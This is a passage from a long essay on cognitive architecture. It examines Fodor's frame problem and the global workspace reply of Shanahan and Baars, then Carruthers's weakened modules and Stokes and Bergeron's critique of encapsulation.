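Limited central access is the only one of the four criteria that global workspace theory requires, and it requires only a mild form. Most of what specialists do must stay out of the workspace while they are doing it. The barrier can be temporary, and for perceived stimuli it often is. In Del Cul's experiment, delaying the mask by a few tens of milliseconds made an unreportable digit reportable.

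## The frame problem and the workspace reply (1983-2005 and after)

Masked priming tests what specialists can do with a single word or number, but people also settle larger questions, such as whether to believe a rumour or which job to take. Fodor held that no module could answer these, because anything the person knows might affect the answer, and he doubted that cognitive science could explain how people do it. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, reply that a global workspace provides the explanation and makes encapsulation much less important. If they are right, the need to keep the amount of processing manageable is no longer a strong reason for global workspace theory to include encapsulated specialists.

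### Fodor's argument

Fodor's argument concerns central systems, which take in the results of perception and settle what to believe and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on modularity reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Central systems have the job of fixing beliefs.
2. Fixing beliefs is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. Encapsulated systems cannot carry out isotropic and Quinean processes.
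4. So encapsulated systems cannot fix beliefs.
5. Modular systems are encapsulated.
6. So fixing beliefs is not modular, and neither are central systems.

A process is isotropic if anything the thinker knows may turn out to be relevant to it. Fodor's model is science, where botany could constrain astronomy if somebody thought of a way to connect them. In Carruthers's example, solar physics bears on evolutionary theory because the age of the sun limits how long natural selection can have been at work. Everyday beliefs are similar. Someone wondering whether a neighbour is away might consider his curtains, the school calendar or a remark he once made about his mother's health, and nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter.

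Fodor calls a process Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if it depends on properties of the whole set of beliefs. His examples of such properties are simplicity, plausibility and conservatism, which means changing existing beliefs as little as possible. If a lamp goes out, the fridge falls silent and a mains-powered clock stops, a blown bulb, a broken motor and a worn-out clock would explain these events separately, but a power cut would explain all three. The power cut is the simpler explanation, but nobody could tell that by considering the lamp alone.

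Isotropy is about which beliefs might matter, while the Quinean property is about how beliefs fit together. A system could find every relevant belief and still be unable to judge which combination was simplest.

According to the encyclopedia, there are three ways to resist the argument: denying that central processes depend on a person's beliefs as a whole, denying that such dependence conflicts with encapsulation, or denying that modules must be encapsulated. The encyclopedia describes the third as the most promising, and Carruthers takes it. Shanahan and Baars instead accept that some thinking is unencapsulated but argue against the pessimistic conclusion Fodor draws from this.

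Fodor expressed that conclusion as a half-joking law that the more global a cognitive process is, "the less anybody understands it". He gave two reasons. A system in which every process can use all the information probably has no distinctive wiring for neuroscientists to find. And science usually proceeds by isolating simple parts that behave much the same alone as they do in place, but an isotropic system has no such parts. Fodor later wrote that even for a question as small as whether to carry an umbrella, the totality of a person's beliefs is "vastly too large a space to have to search".

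### From logic to Dennett's robot

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in artificial intelligence. A program that reasons in formal logic may know that painting an object changes its colour, but it cannot conclude that the object stays where it is without a further statement to that effect. Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that M actions and N properties require almost M × N such statements. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. Researchers have largely solved this version of the problem.

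Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a mind finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows. They disagree about its exact form, and *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) distinguishes six versions.

Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem with a robot that has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces all the consequences of an action beforehand, and it is still proving facts about the wagon's wheels when the bomb goes off. They program a third to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it has to examine each one to find out whether it is relevant, so it is blown up too. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: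 when to stop thinking".

### Is a large store hard to search?

Shanahan and Baars ask what would make an unencapsulated process too slow. Computer scientists measure a task's difficulty by how the time it takes grows with its size, n. Doubling n roughly doubles the time for an O(n) task and roughly quadruples it for an O(n²) task. They call a task intractable if the best known methods take exponentially longer as n grows. Other tasks are *undecidable*, meaning that no method can be guaranteed to produce an answer.

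Fodor treats thinking as a kind of logical proof, and proof in a logic rich enough to describe relations between things is undecidable. But if an encapsulated module reasons in the same logic, its task is undecidable too, and Fodor does not regard modules as mysterious. So undecidability cannot be what distinguishes central thought, and his concern must be that n, the number of beliefs that might matter, is too large. Shanahan and Baars reply that a large n is often harmless. A program can find an item in a balanced, ordered tree in O(log n) steps, because each comparison eliminates about half of the remaining items.

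Suppose a person has a million beliefs, and checking one belief or comparing two takes 10 milliseconds. The table shows how long several ways of searching would take. When specialists share the search, their results compete in pairs until one is left.

| Arrangement | Steps that must follow one another | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One searcher checks every belief | 1,000,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| One searcher uses an ordered tree | 20 | 0.2 seconds |
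| 1,000 specialists check 1,000 beliefs each | 1,000 checks and 10 rounds of competition | 10.1 seconds |
| 1,000,000 specialists check one belief each | 1 check and 20 rounds of competition | 0.21 seconds |

The ordered tree is fast only because somebody has already sorted the beliefs by the feature that the search uses. A person can look up "umbrella" in an alphabetical list, but no list is sorted by relevance to a question that nobody has asked before. Shanahan concedes in his encyclopedia entry that although a search engine can find every web page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", the mystery is how a mind could work out that bananas and mandolins matter to its task.

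Parallel search needs no sorting, because it checks every belief. It does not reduce the total number of checks, so it saves time only by using more hardware. Shanahan and Baars think the brain has enough hardware for this, since it has about 100 billion neurons and many trillions of synapses.

Parallel search has more difficulty with facts that matter only in combination. Suppose a person deciding whether to take an umbrella knows that tonight's talk is at the museum and that a covered walkway joins the museum to the station. Neither fact settles the question alone. A million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs, and a million specialists sharing them equally would need 83 minutes to check them all. With a workspace, the search could take two rounds: one specialist broadcasts the venue, and then the specialist that stores the walkway fact responds. A serial channel therefore has an advantage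 over parallel search alone, but the advantage depends on some specialist having already rated the venue as worth broadcasting.

Shanahan and Baars consider a related worry, that a person's beliefs could have a relevant consequence the person has never drawn, even if nothing about those beliefs indicated its relevance. They set the worry aside because people also overlook many consequences of what they know, and because the frame problem concerns the connections that people do make. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect reasoning, but their argument about search does not explain how people sometimes combine facts that seem irrelevant on their own.

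### Relevance as a job for the specialists

Shanahan and Baars suspect that Fodor imagines a single central process that chooses what information to fetch, while the modules wait for its requests. To interpret an inkblot, this process would check whether it was a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached an elephant. In a workspace architecture, a specialist that constantly checks for elephant shapes would respond to the blot without a request. A strong enough response would enter the workspace and reach all the other specialists.

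They add that a programmer can implement this in several ways. For example, each specialist could compute a value for its own relevance to the current situation, and a winner-takes-all rule could then admit the specialist with the highest value to the workspace. The broadcast changes the situation, the specialists compute new values, and the cycle repeats. Conscious thought therefore proceeds one step at a time, though each step results from many computations done in parallel.

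Shanahan and Baars leave open what code the workspace uses, as Baars did in 1988, but they mention perceptual images and natural language as possibilities. The architecture's most useful feature for the frame problem is that it can integrate the results of specialists that work in quite different ways.

### Three models of analogy

Shanahan and Baars admit that the inkblot is only a case of resemblance. Their main evidence comes from computer models of analogy. Fodor treats analogy as the extreme case of isotropy because it connects subjects that nobody had thought relevant to each other.

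Most of these models follow the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people understand a new case, the *target*, by matching its structure to that of a remembered case, the *base*. If somebody understands the heart by comparing it to a pump, the heart matches the pump, blood matches water and vessels match pipes. Each element may have only one partner, and people prefer matches that preserve a deep structure of relations. One program, the Structure Mapping Engine, can find such a match in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the cases. But the program has to be given both cases. The frame problem arises earlier, when a person thinking about hearts has to retrieve pumps from everything they remember.

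ARCS, by Paul Thagard and colleagues (1990), retrieves bases in two stages. It selects candidates using measures of similarity in meaning supplied by its designers, then checks how well each satisfies general constraints on a good analogy. For n candidates and m propositions in the largest case, building the network of constraints takes O(n²m⁴) time on a serial machine in the worst case. If the number of candidates grew 10,000-fold, the time could grow 100 million-fold. The designers say the network would then settle into a solution in constant time on parallel hardware instead of O(n), but this does not remove the n²m⁴ term. ARCS did better than the worst case in their experiments, but with a fairly small set of candidates. Shanahan and Baars therefore think that ARCS gives their argument only modest support.

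MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen") gives better results. It applies a quick, crude filter to the whole store, then runs the Structure Mapping Engine on the few candidates that remain. At each stage, independent matchers compare the target with one base each, and a selector chooses among their results. With enough parallel hardware, the matching takes O(m) time in the worst case and usually less, however many bases there are. Choosing among the results may take longer as the store grows, but in the table above the choice between a million results took only 20 rounds. Shanahan and Baars compare the matchers to specialists, the selector to attention, and the system's working memory to the workspace. They concede that other parallel architectures would fit MAC/FAC equally well, so it supports the claim that isotropic retrieval can be fast, but not that it needs a workspace.

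Shanahan and Baars take their evidence for the workspace itself from LISA, a model of analogy by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak (1997). Hummel and Holyoak had objected that earlier programs hold far more possible matches in working memory than people can. LISA activates the propositions in its working memory one at a time, and those in its long-term memory respond in parallel to the pattern of meaning each one produces. The active proposition corresponds to the content of the workspace, and its effect on long-term memory corresponds to the broadcast. LISA also reproduces some human limitations, such as difficulty with unnatural analogies and sensitivity to the order in which information arrives.

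Hummel and Holyoak gave no formal analysis of LISA's complexity. Shanahan and Baars infer from its design that retrieval time would not grow with the size of the memory store if the hardware were parallel enough. LISA's success is good evidence that analogy combines a narrow serial process with a wide parallel one. It is weaker evidence that the brain solves the relevance problem this way, because LISA retrieves memories by similarity of meaning. Similarity may be a good sign of relevance in analogies, but it is often a poor one elsewhere, as with the covered walkway, which is relevant to the umbrella but does not resemble it.

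### What the reply does to encapsulation

Shanahan and Baars conclude that the workspace leaves the importance of encapsulation "much diminished" and that the frame problem is "dissolved". No process in their architecture has special powers. A specialist can handle an aspect of perception, long-term planning, problem solving, language understanding or production, the choice of actions, or any other process a theorist posits. Planning, which Fodor assigned to the central systems, is done by one or more specialists with the same access to the workspace as the rest. The breadth of central thought comes from many specialists contributing to a sequence of broadcasts.

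This conclusion about what fast thinking requires does not show that actual specialists are unencapsulated. Each matcher in MAC/FAC consults only its input (the target) and its own store (one base), so it is encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Yet the matchers together can retrieve a case on any subject, so an isotropic process can be made of encapsulated parts. Shanahan and Baars themselves say that global workspace theory is consistent with a modular view of the mind.

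The reply does need some limit on how much each specialist consults. If a million specialists each went through all million beliefs, each would need 2 hours 47 minutes, and working in parallel would save no time. But a limit on what a specialist consults is weaker than encapsulation, which limits what it *could* consult. A specialist could have access to every belief but usually consult only 20. The encyclopedia's entry on modularity attributes this distinction to Richard Samuels, who used it in 2005 against Carruthers's argument that only partly closed systems can compute fast enough.

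Samuels's distinction removes the argument that a specialist must be encapsulated to be fast. However, an unencapsulated specialist still has to choose the right 20 beliefs to look up, which is a smaller version of the frame problem. Encapsulation avoids this difficulty by fixing in advance which beliefs the specialist can consult, but the specialist then misses any relevant belief outside its store.

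### How a specialist could rate its own relevance

The same difficulty affects the ratings specialists give themselves. Suppose the woman at the party overhears somebody say no trains will run after ten. The remark matters much less to her if she lives next door than if she came by train. An encapsulated speech specialist can recognise the words, but it can't rate the remark's relevance to her unless her travel plans are in its store.

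Shanahan and Baars could reply that her plans may have been broadcast earlier, so that a travel specialist is already primed to respond to news about trains. That specialist could even be encapsulated, since it received the plans as input and kept them. But the remark still has to reach the travel specialist, either through a direct link from the speech specialist or through a broadcast. A broadcast would require the remark to win a competition before anything had recognised its importance, which is Baars's Threshold Paradox again. A direct link avoids this problem but has to exist before the remark is made. They could also reply that attention, guided by her current goals, might boost the remark during the competition. But then something other than the specialists is judging relevance, and Shanahan and Baars want to leave that judgement to the specialists.

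The blog Conscious Entities raises a more general objection. If every fact that might matter needs its own specialist, there is no limit to the number of specialists. One has to notice that the bomb will come out with the wagon, but others will notice that the wheels turn fewer times than the room has walls, fewer times than the number of walls plus one, and so on. All of these would signal at once and drown out the warning about the bomb. If the system includes only relevant specialists, or responds only to relevant signals, the original problem of determining what is relevant returns.

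This objection is strong if the specialists have to cover every possible deduction. Lloyd Rice, a reader of the blog, replied that they have to cover only what the person has experienced, and guessed that several thousand might be enough if each could respond to approximate matches. People learn that carried things move with their carriers, and nobody has reason to acquire a specialist that compares wheels with walls. Rice's reply is plausible for familiar situations, but it means that evolution and learning had already determined much of what is relevant before the robot entered the room, and the workspace only uses the result.

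Learning may also explain where the ratings come from. In Dehaene's 1998 simulation of the Stroop task, for example, whatever had led to reward counted as relevant. This explanation works for tasks that people repeat, but it can't explain how someone sees a connection the first time it matters.

Rivers (2018), in *Can Global Workspace Theory Solve the Frame Problem?*, argues that the theory fails at this point. She writes that its defenders appeal to the speed of parallel search, wide access to information and the ability to combine it, but that a system also needs norms for recognising what is relevant. The dissertation *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* instead rejects the norm of rationality behind Fodor's argument, because no mind could satisfy it, and outlines how a workspace could meet the remaining engineering challenges.

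It is reasonable to drop a standard that people themselves do not meet. But Fodor is also right to answer, as Shanahan's encyclopedia entry reports, that an appeal to human limitations does not explain how a mind separates what it considers from what it ignores, so "dissolved" claims too much. The 2005 reply shows that an unencapsulated mind need not be hopelessly slow. It also gives a plausible account of how relevant information reaches the rest of the mind once a specialist has rated it highly, but it does not explain how specialists come to make good ratings.

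### Simplicity and conservatism

Shanahan and Baars concentrate on finding relevant information, so their reply bears more on isotropy than on Quinean properties. The example of the failed appliances shows why winner-takes-all competition may not handle Quinean properties. Suppose the lamp, fridge and clock specialists each give a rating of 0.6 to a local fault, such as a blown bulb, and 0.4 to a power cut. If the workspace admits only the explanation with the highest individual rating, it never admits the power cut, even though that is the best overall explanation.

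Cooperation between specialists, which Baars allows, would help. If the workspace adds up the support for each message, the power cut has more, 1.2 to 0.6. But simplicity is not generally a sum. If the neighbour's lights are on, the power cut requires a further assumption, perhaps that it affects only one house, and how much this complicates the explanation depends on what else the person believes. Fodor likewise argued in 2008 that someone who believes P and is deciding whether to add Q or R cannot find the simpler combination by evaluating P, Q and R separately.

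Fodor inferred that judgements of simplicity cannot be computations, because computations depend only on the form of symbols, and a symbol's form stays the same whatever other beliefs accompany it. Schneider, in *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, calls this the Globality Problem and separates it from the Relevance Problem, which corresponds to isotropy. Her counterexample is a simple chess program with two stored plans, one that brings out the bishop early and one that brings out the rook. After the opponent's first move, the program must pick the simpler plan. The move's effect on a plan's simplicity depends on the rest of the plan, so Fodor's argument would imply that the program is not computing, which is absurd.

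Schneider also explains the argument's mistake. A symbol can make the same contribution everywhere and still have different effects, because those effects also depend on the other symbols and the program's rules. In logic, the same premise can produce a contradiction in one argument and be harmless in another, and a machine can detect the difference by form alone. This seems right, and it defeats the claim that Quinean thinking in principle cannot be computation.

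Schneider's chess example does less to solve the Relevance Problem. Chess programs cannot examine every continuation, so they use rules of thumb to select the moves worth considering. This shows that a computational system can face a relevance problem, but the rules of chess fix in advance what could matter, and central thought has no such rules. Schneider treats relevance as an unsolved empirical problem and proposes the workspace as an outline of the solution. She also uses the workspace to replace the view that the central system is a single processor in one place, because workspace neurons lie in many parts of the cortex.

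A workspace might also help with Quinean properties if it tested one proposal at a time. It could broadcast "power cut", and any specialist with conflicting information, such as one that had detected the neighbour's lights, could then signal the conflict. A mind that dropped proposals when these signals were strong would be conservative, even if no part of it measured conservatism. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, gives a general reason to expect this. Conservatism is a tendency of a person's beliefs as a whole, and a process that produces such a tendency need not itself be global.

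Simplicity is harder to produce in this way, because a needlessly complicated explanation may conflict with nothing the person knows. Some specialist would have to compare whole explanations, and a workspace that holds only a few items could deliver only small ones. The three failed appliances might fit in the workspace, but the person's beliefs as a whole would not. Fodor's argument requires that people actually weigh the simplicity of all their beliefs together. Wilson denies that the norms of rationality show that people do this, because limited minds often only approximate them.

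## Carruthers's weaker modules (2002-2015)

Shanahan and Baars allow a specialist to do any job, including planning, and do not say whether it has to be a module. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that nearly every part of the mind is a module, including the parts that reason and decide, a view called *massive modularity*. Fodor had ruled it out because any belief might bear on any other. Carruthers answers that many modules can produce flexible thought together if they share a channel that all of them can read. The result looks much like a global workspace whose specialists are all modules, but his modules meet few of Fodor's criteria.

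### What Carruthers strikes out

In *On Fodor's Problem* (2003), Carruthers argued that a module for reasoning takes concepts as input and delivers concepts as output, so it cannot have shallow outputs or the kind of dedicated sense organ that a vision module has. *Moderately Massive Modularity*, published the same year, kept most of Fodor's other criteria. Modules were still fast and mandatory, broke down in characteristic ways and ran procedures that the rest of the mind could not inspect.

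Carruthers, in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), went much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early passage in which he drops sense organs, shallow outputs, speed, innateness and encapsulation as requirements for a module, because massive modularity would otherwise not be "even remotely plausible". Fifty pages later he also drops domain specificity, automatic operation and separate brain circuits for each module. The table applies both lists to Fodor's nine marks.

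| Fodor's mark | Early in the 2006 book | Later in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Yes, for all or almost all modules | No |
| Mandatory operation | Yes | No |
| Limited central access | Perhaps | Yes |
| Speed | No | No |
| Encapsulation | No | Only in a weaker sense |
| Shallow outputs | No | No |
| Fixed neural architecture | Yes, possibly in scattered areas | No, since modules may share parts |
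| Characteristic breakdown | Yes | Yes |
| Characteristic development | No | No |

Carruthers keeps two of Fodor's criteria. A module can fail while other systems continue to work, and other systems cannot monitor its inner processing. He compares the mind to a hi-fi, in which the other components still play when the tape deck breaks and the owner can replace only the speakers.

His argument for the first mark is evolutionary. Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, the Spanish version of a 2007 chapter, borrows Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers. One adds tiny parts one at a time and may have to start again after an interruption. The other builds small assemblies first, so he loses little work when interrupted. Carruthers expects evolution to work like the second watchmaker and build minds from separable parts. But biological traits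 do not always change separately. The encyclopedia's example is having two lungs, which depends on the same developmental mechanisms as the body's symmetry.

Carruthers defends limited central access on similar grounds. If another system used a module's inner steps, evolution could not change those steps without changing that system too. The encyclopedia's objection is that a monitoring system might work the same way whatever it monitored. Global workspace theory doesn't depend on Carruthers's argument, because it has its own explanation of limited central access.

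### Narrow-scope and wide-scope encapsulation

In 2003 Carruthers still thought that modules for reasoning could be encapsulated. He pointed out that encapsulation limits the information a system can consult, not the input it can accept. A system for working out what other people think could accept a sentence about banks, horses or the weather and still be encapsulated, as long as it processed the sentence using only its own store of information.

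By 2006 Carruthers was distinguishing two kinds of encapsulation. A system is *narrow-scope encapsulated* if it cannot draw on any outside information while processing its input, which is Fodor's condition. It is *wide-scope encapsulated* if it can draw on some outside information but not all of it. The encyclopedia notes that the second name is somewhat misleading, because a system that draws on any outside information is unencapsulated in Fodor's sense.

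Two rules of thumb studied by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues illustrate the difference. Under the recognition rule, someone who has heard of only one of two German cities judges that city to be the larger. A system that followed this rule alone would be narrow-scope encapsulated, because once it had recognised only one of the names, nothing else the person believed could change its answer.

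The second rule, "take the best", also works for people who recognise both cities. It starts from the feature that has best predicted size in the past, such as having a football team in the first division. If only one city has such a team, the rule picks that city. Otherwise it moves on to the next-best predictor. A system that followed this rule would look up a few beliefs held elsewhere and ignore the rest. It would be wide-scope encapsulated if it could not access some beliefs.

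Carruthers admits that this is not clearly true. Somebody who thinks crime rates are the best predictor will look up crime rates, and in principle any belief could be used in this way. He suggests that a person's current opinions about predictors define a temporary database, which is all the system can consult for that question, but he concedes that this solution seems forced.

The difficulty comes from an ambiguity in "not all of it". The phrase may mean that some beliefs are always out of the system's reach, or that the system can reach any belief but not all of them on one occasion. "Take the best" clearly meets only the second condition.

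### The tractability argument

Carruthers used encapsulation in an argument for massive modularity. A computation is *tractable*, in his sense, if a brain can complete it with the time and resources it has. The encyclopedia sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. All mental computations must be tractable.
3. Only wide-scope encapsulated systems can compute tractably.
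4. So the mind consists entirely of wide-scope encapsulated systems.
5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The reasoning is that a system open to all information would need an instruction for what to do after meeting each item, which would make its procedures too complicated to run.

Samuels objects to this step, arguing that a system can have access to everything without consulting all of it. The "take the best" rule shows how this might work in a mind, because it stops the search as soon as one feature separates the cities. Carruthers accepts that rules of this kind undermine his argument as philosophers usually understand it, and concludes that he has to revise the notion of a module. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, he says outright that modules need not be encapsulated.

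He also distinguishes two ways for a computation to be intractable. A system that compared each new belief with every old one, looking for contradictions, would use too much information. Another might check whether just 138 beliefs are consistent by going through every combination of true and false. It would use little information but need 2^138 steps, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Even if each step took only as long as light takes to cross a proton, the system would not finish within 20 billion years.

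Encapsulation does not help in the second case, since the 138 beliefs could be the system's entire private store. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Brooke-Wilson argued in 2023 that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability, and the two examples support both parts of that claim.

Carruthers could defend the third step by saying that wide-scope encapsulation means only that a system never takes in everything at once. But then the fifth step fails, because a single all-purpose reasoner that looked up a few beliefs at a time would be encapsulated in this sense, and nobody would call a mind made up of one such reasoner massively modular.

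### How the modules think together

Carruthers's account of flexible thinking starts from the problem of combining information from different modules, and it does not depend on the tractability argument. Suppose one module represents the shape of a room and another represents the properties of objects. The first can locate a hidden object in the corner with a long wall to its left, and the second can locate it near the red wall. The disoriented rats in Cheng's experiments used only the shape of the room.

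Carruthers proposes that the language system combines the two. It receives thoughts from all the reasoning modules, because people can talk about any of these thoughts. It can also put one phrase inside another, so it can form a single sentence that places the object in the corner with the long wall on the left, near the red wall.

The language system both produces and understands speech. When a person forms a sentence without saying it aloud, they may hear it in imagination, as inner speech. The half of the system that understands speech then turns the imagined sentence into a *mental model*, a representation similar to a perception. The reasoning modules can use this model because they already take input from perception. This may answer a question Baars left open, about what code the broadcast uses, because specialists that share no other code could all use something in the form of a perception.

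An example from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny shows how one problem might pass through several cycles. A man called Max hears his confederate claim to have drawn money from their London bank that day, and wonders whether it is true. Currie and Sterelny used the case against modules for reasoning, since a public holiday, a blackout in London or a sighting of the man in New York could all be relevant. Carruthers replies with a sequence of steps:

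- The system for reading minds works out that the claim is a lie if the confederate believes he did not draw the money. It also stores the rule that people know whether they have recently done something noticeable. The question becomes whether he drew it.
- Max asks himself this question. A system that knows about the day's events answers that the banks were closed, so the man cannot have drawn the money.
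- The mind-reading system takes this answer as new input and concludes that the man is lying.

The mind-reading system never searches Max's knowledge of banking hours. It receives one fact about them as input, so it could be encapsulated even in Fodor's sense. Carruthers's account of language allows such exchanges to pass through inner speech, though he does not say they all have to. Max would hear the question in his mind, every module would receive it, and the one that could would produce the answer.

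Max then has to decide what to do. *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* describes a decision module that accepts beliefs and desires on any subject. In the version Carruthers sketches, it starts from the strongest desire and searches for a belief about how to satisfy it. If Max most wants his money back, the module might find the belief that a threat would work. It then checks whether he can make the threat. If he can't, it searches for something that would enable him to, and after a fixed number of attempts it moves to his next strongest desire. Before acting, Max might rehearse the threat in his imagination, and his mind-reading system could take the imagined scene as input and predict that the man would run away.

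Something has to select the questions and send them to the right places. Carruthers thinks that a non-modular executive system could do this, but that what Dan Sperber calls a "virtual executive" would work equally well. In a virtual executive, general principles of salience and relevance select the questions. Such an executive resembles the competition for a workspace, and it has the same weakness as Shanahan and Baars's proposal. The example starts with a doubt about the confederate and a module that happens to contain information about the banks, so it does not explain how Max's mind finds relevant facts.

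Carruthers also concedes that people can entertain suppositions that no module or set of modules could have produced, such as that somebody has moved the hidden object. He thinks small additions to the architecture would be enough to explain this. He called his 2003 view *moderately* massive modularity because he accepted that conscious thought can range over any subject, in a central arena that is built from modules but is not itself a module.

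### From inner speech to the sensory workspace

The role that the 2003 version gives language is hard to reconcile with Carruthers's own evidence. He cites people with aphasia, who lose much of their language but keep much of the rest of their thinking, as evidence that the mind has separable parts. If only sentences could connect the modules, these people should have great difficulty combining information from different topics. Carruthers could reply that they may keep enough inner speech to do this, or that pictures and other images can also connect modules. The second reply is better, because a reasoning module that can take input from a mental model of a sentence should also be able to take input from a remembered scene.

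Carruthers's *The Centered Mind* (2015) adopts the idea of global broadcast and applies it to working memory. He argues that conscious thought always has a sensory basis in what a person sees or hears, the images they call up, the actions they rehearse in imagination, or their inner speech. Concepts can be part of these perceptions and images, so a person may see or imagine something *as* a bank. In his view, beliefs, goals and decisions never enter the workspace themselves. They work unconsciously, and influence conscious thought by directing attention and determining which images a person calls up.

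This proposal differs from the one in the 2003 paper *Moderately Massive Modularity*, which mentions two explanations of why inner speech is conscious: its similarity to perception, or its relation to the mind-reading system, which can represent a person's own thoughts. The paper does not appeal to broadcast as such. The 2015 book also limits the workspace's contents more strictly than Dehaene's theory, which allows abstract goals and plans. This limit implies little about how isolated the specialists have to be.

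### Modules defined only by function

In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), the psychologists Barrett and Kurzban drop Fodor's list of criteria and define a module as a mechanism that natural selection has specialised for a function, such as recognising faces or choosing food. Whether a module is automatic or encapsulated depends on its function. They compare modules to organs such as skin, the liver and the eye, which nobody would expect to share one list of features.

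Such a module may have access to a wide range of information but use only what fits its procedures. An internet search engine, for example, is specialised but has access to the whole internet. Barrett and Kurzban add that a system can be encapsulated against one kind of information and open to another. In experiments by Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces although they knew it was fudge. The system that produces disgust seems to respond to what they see but not to what they know.

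Barrett also proposed an answer to Fodor's *Input Problem*. Fodor argued that if every module handles one kind of input, something must look at all the inputs and send each to the right module, and that this sorter cannot itself be specialised. Barrett replied that no sorter is needed if modules work like enzymes. Many enzymes share one pool of chemicals, and each acts only on molecules that fit it. Modules could likewise put their results into a shared workspace, where each would respond to whatever matched its requirements.

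The enzyme model explains how a broadcast could reach the right specialist without being addressed to it, but it does not yet describe a global workspace. Many different molecules are available in the pool at once, whereas a global workspace has a small capacity and holds its contents one after another. The model would explain how information is shared, but not the lost sentence at the party or the attentional blink.

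### Stokes and Bergeron's dilemma

Stokes and Bergeron argue in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation* that modularity fails if modules must be encapsulated and explains too little if they need not be. Both objections apply to Carruthers because, on the encyclopedia's reading, he accepts that perceptual modules are narrow-scope encapsulated and weakens the condition only for modules that reason and decide.

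Their evidence that perception is not encapsulated comes mainly from tasks in which people adjust an image while looking at it. Witzel and colleagues (2011) asked people to adjust pictures of familiar objects until they looked grey. For objects with a typical colour, people went slightly past grey, by an average of 3.31% on the researchers' index. They overshot by 10.3% for the blue Nivea tin, apparently because a perfectly grey tin still looked a little blue. There was no such effect for socks and golf balls.

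Stokes and Bergeron reply to Fodor's defenders that evolution cannot have prepared vision for logos and cartoon characters. But a visual system could *learn* the usual colours of objects and store them itself, in which case it might still be encapsulated. An experiment by Levin and Banaji (2006) is harder to explain in this way. People matched a grey patch to a face with racially ambiguous features. On a scale of 256 levels, they chose a patch about half a level darker than the face when a label on the instruction screen called the face "Black", and about 16 levels lighter when the label said "White". The encyclopedia reports that sceptics attribute results of this general kind to judgement, memory or attention, so such results do not settle the matter.

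Psychologists often infer two modules from opposite pairs of patients, such as those who have lost only face recognition and those who have lost only object recognition. Stokes and Bergeron object that if these modules were unencapsulated and needed information from other systems, damage to those systems could produce the same pattern while both modules remained intact. They also find the idea of an unencapsulated module contradictory, because a module that needs another system's information to do its job fails when that system fails, and so is not separable from it. They contrast this with Carruthers's own example of a hi-fi, in which a CD player needs an amplifier to be heard but reads the disc without its help.

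This objection is partly right. The more a system relies on others, the less a pattern of damage reveals about it. But an encapsulated module also relies on others for its input. For example, a fault in the pathway that carries the outlines of faces would stop face recognition without damaging the face module. The contradiction also disappears if a module can use outside information without needing it. A mind-reading system that gets no answer about the banks still reaches a conclusion, though a less informed one.

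Barrett and Kurzban largely avoid the objection, because they do not infer modules mainly from brain damage. They rely instead on predictions about which information should affect a system, given its function. In one experiment they describe, people checked a rule that anyone who works for 15 years receives a pension. Those who took the worker's side tended to look for employers who withheld a pension, while those who took the employer's side looked for workers who received one without having earned it. The theory that people have a specialised system for detecting cheats predicts this difference, whether or not that system is encapsulated.

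In this weaker sense, "module" contributes little to the explanation. Stokes and Bergeron note that without separability, modularity amounts to dividing the mind into parts with different functions, which few people dispute. Barrett and Kurzban nearly agree, since they think asking how a system computes is more useful than asking whether it is modular.

### What workspace theory needs from a module

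Global workspace theory does not need the explanatory force that Stokes and Bergeron want to protect, because it does not have to explain why one patient can no longer recognize faces and another can no longer recognize objects. In the cases it relies on, such as blindsight, a specialist does its work without the person being aware of the result. To explain these cases, the theory needs specialists that can work when the workspace holds something else or when the workspace's signals do not reach them.

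Stokes and Bergeron capture this with their substitute for modularity, *functional independence*. A system is functionally independent of another, for a given operation, if it has the machinery to perform the operation even if the other computes nothing. Broca's area, which helps to produce speech, uses information about sounds from a region of the temporal lobe, so it is not encapsulated from that region. But Broca's area can still put things in order without that region, and seems to do so in music and in actions. A specialist in a workspace theory needs this kind of independence from the workspace, though it may depend on several other specialists for its information.

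The specialists must be independent of the workspace and also differ in what they know. Wide-scope encapsulation does not guarantee this difference, because a system that could reach every belief except one would satisfy the condition, and a mind made of such systems would gain almost nothing from a broadcast. Fodor's narrow-scope condition would guarantee it, but is stricter than Carruthers's example requires. Max's broadcast is useful because his mind-reading system does not already have the fact about the banks, and the broadcast would be just as useful if that system could consult a few other stores directly.

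In his 2006 book, Carruthers expects modules to consult each other directly. In passages that Stokes and Bergeron quote, he says that a mind-reading system may need to query "a whole range of other systems" to solve a problem. If every module could query any other about anything, there would be little need for inner speech. His claims about direct queries and inner speech are consistent only if direct queries run along a limited number of established routes and the shared channel handles questions for which no route exists.

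## Learned specialists and fixed neural architecture (since 1992)

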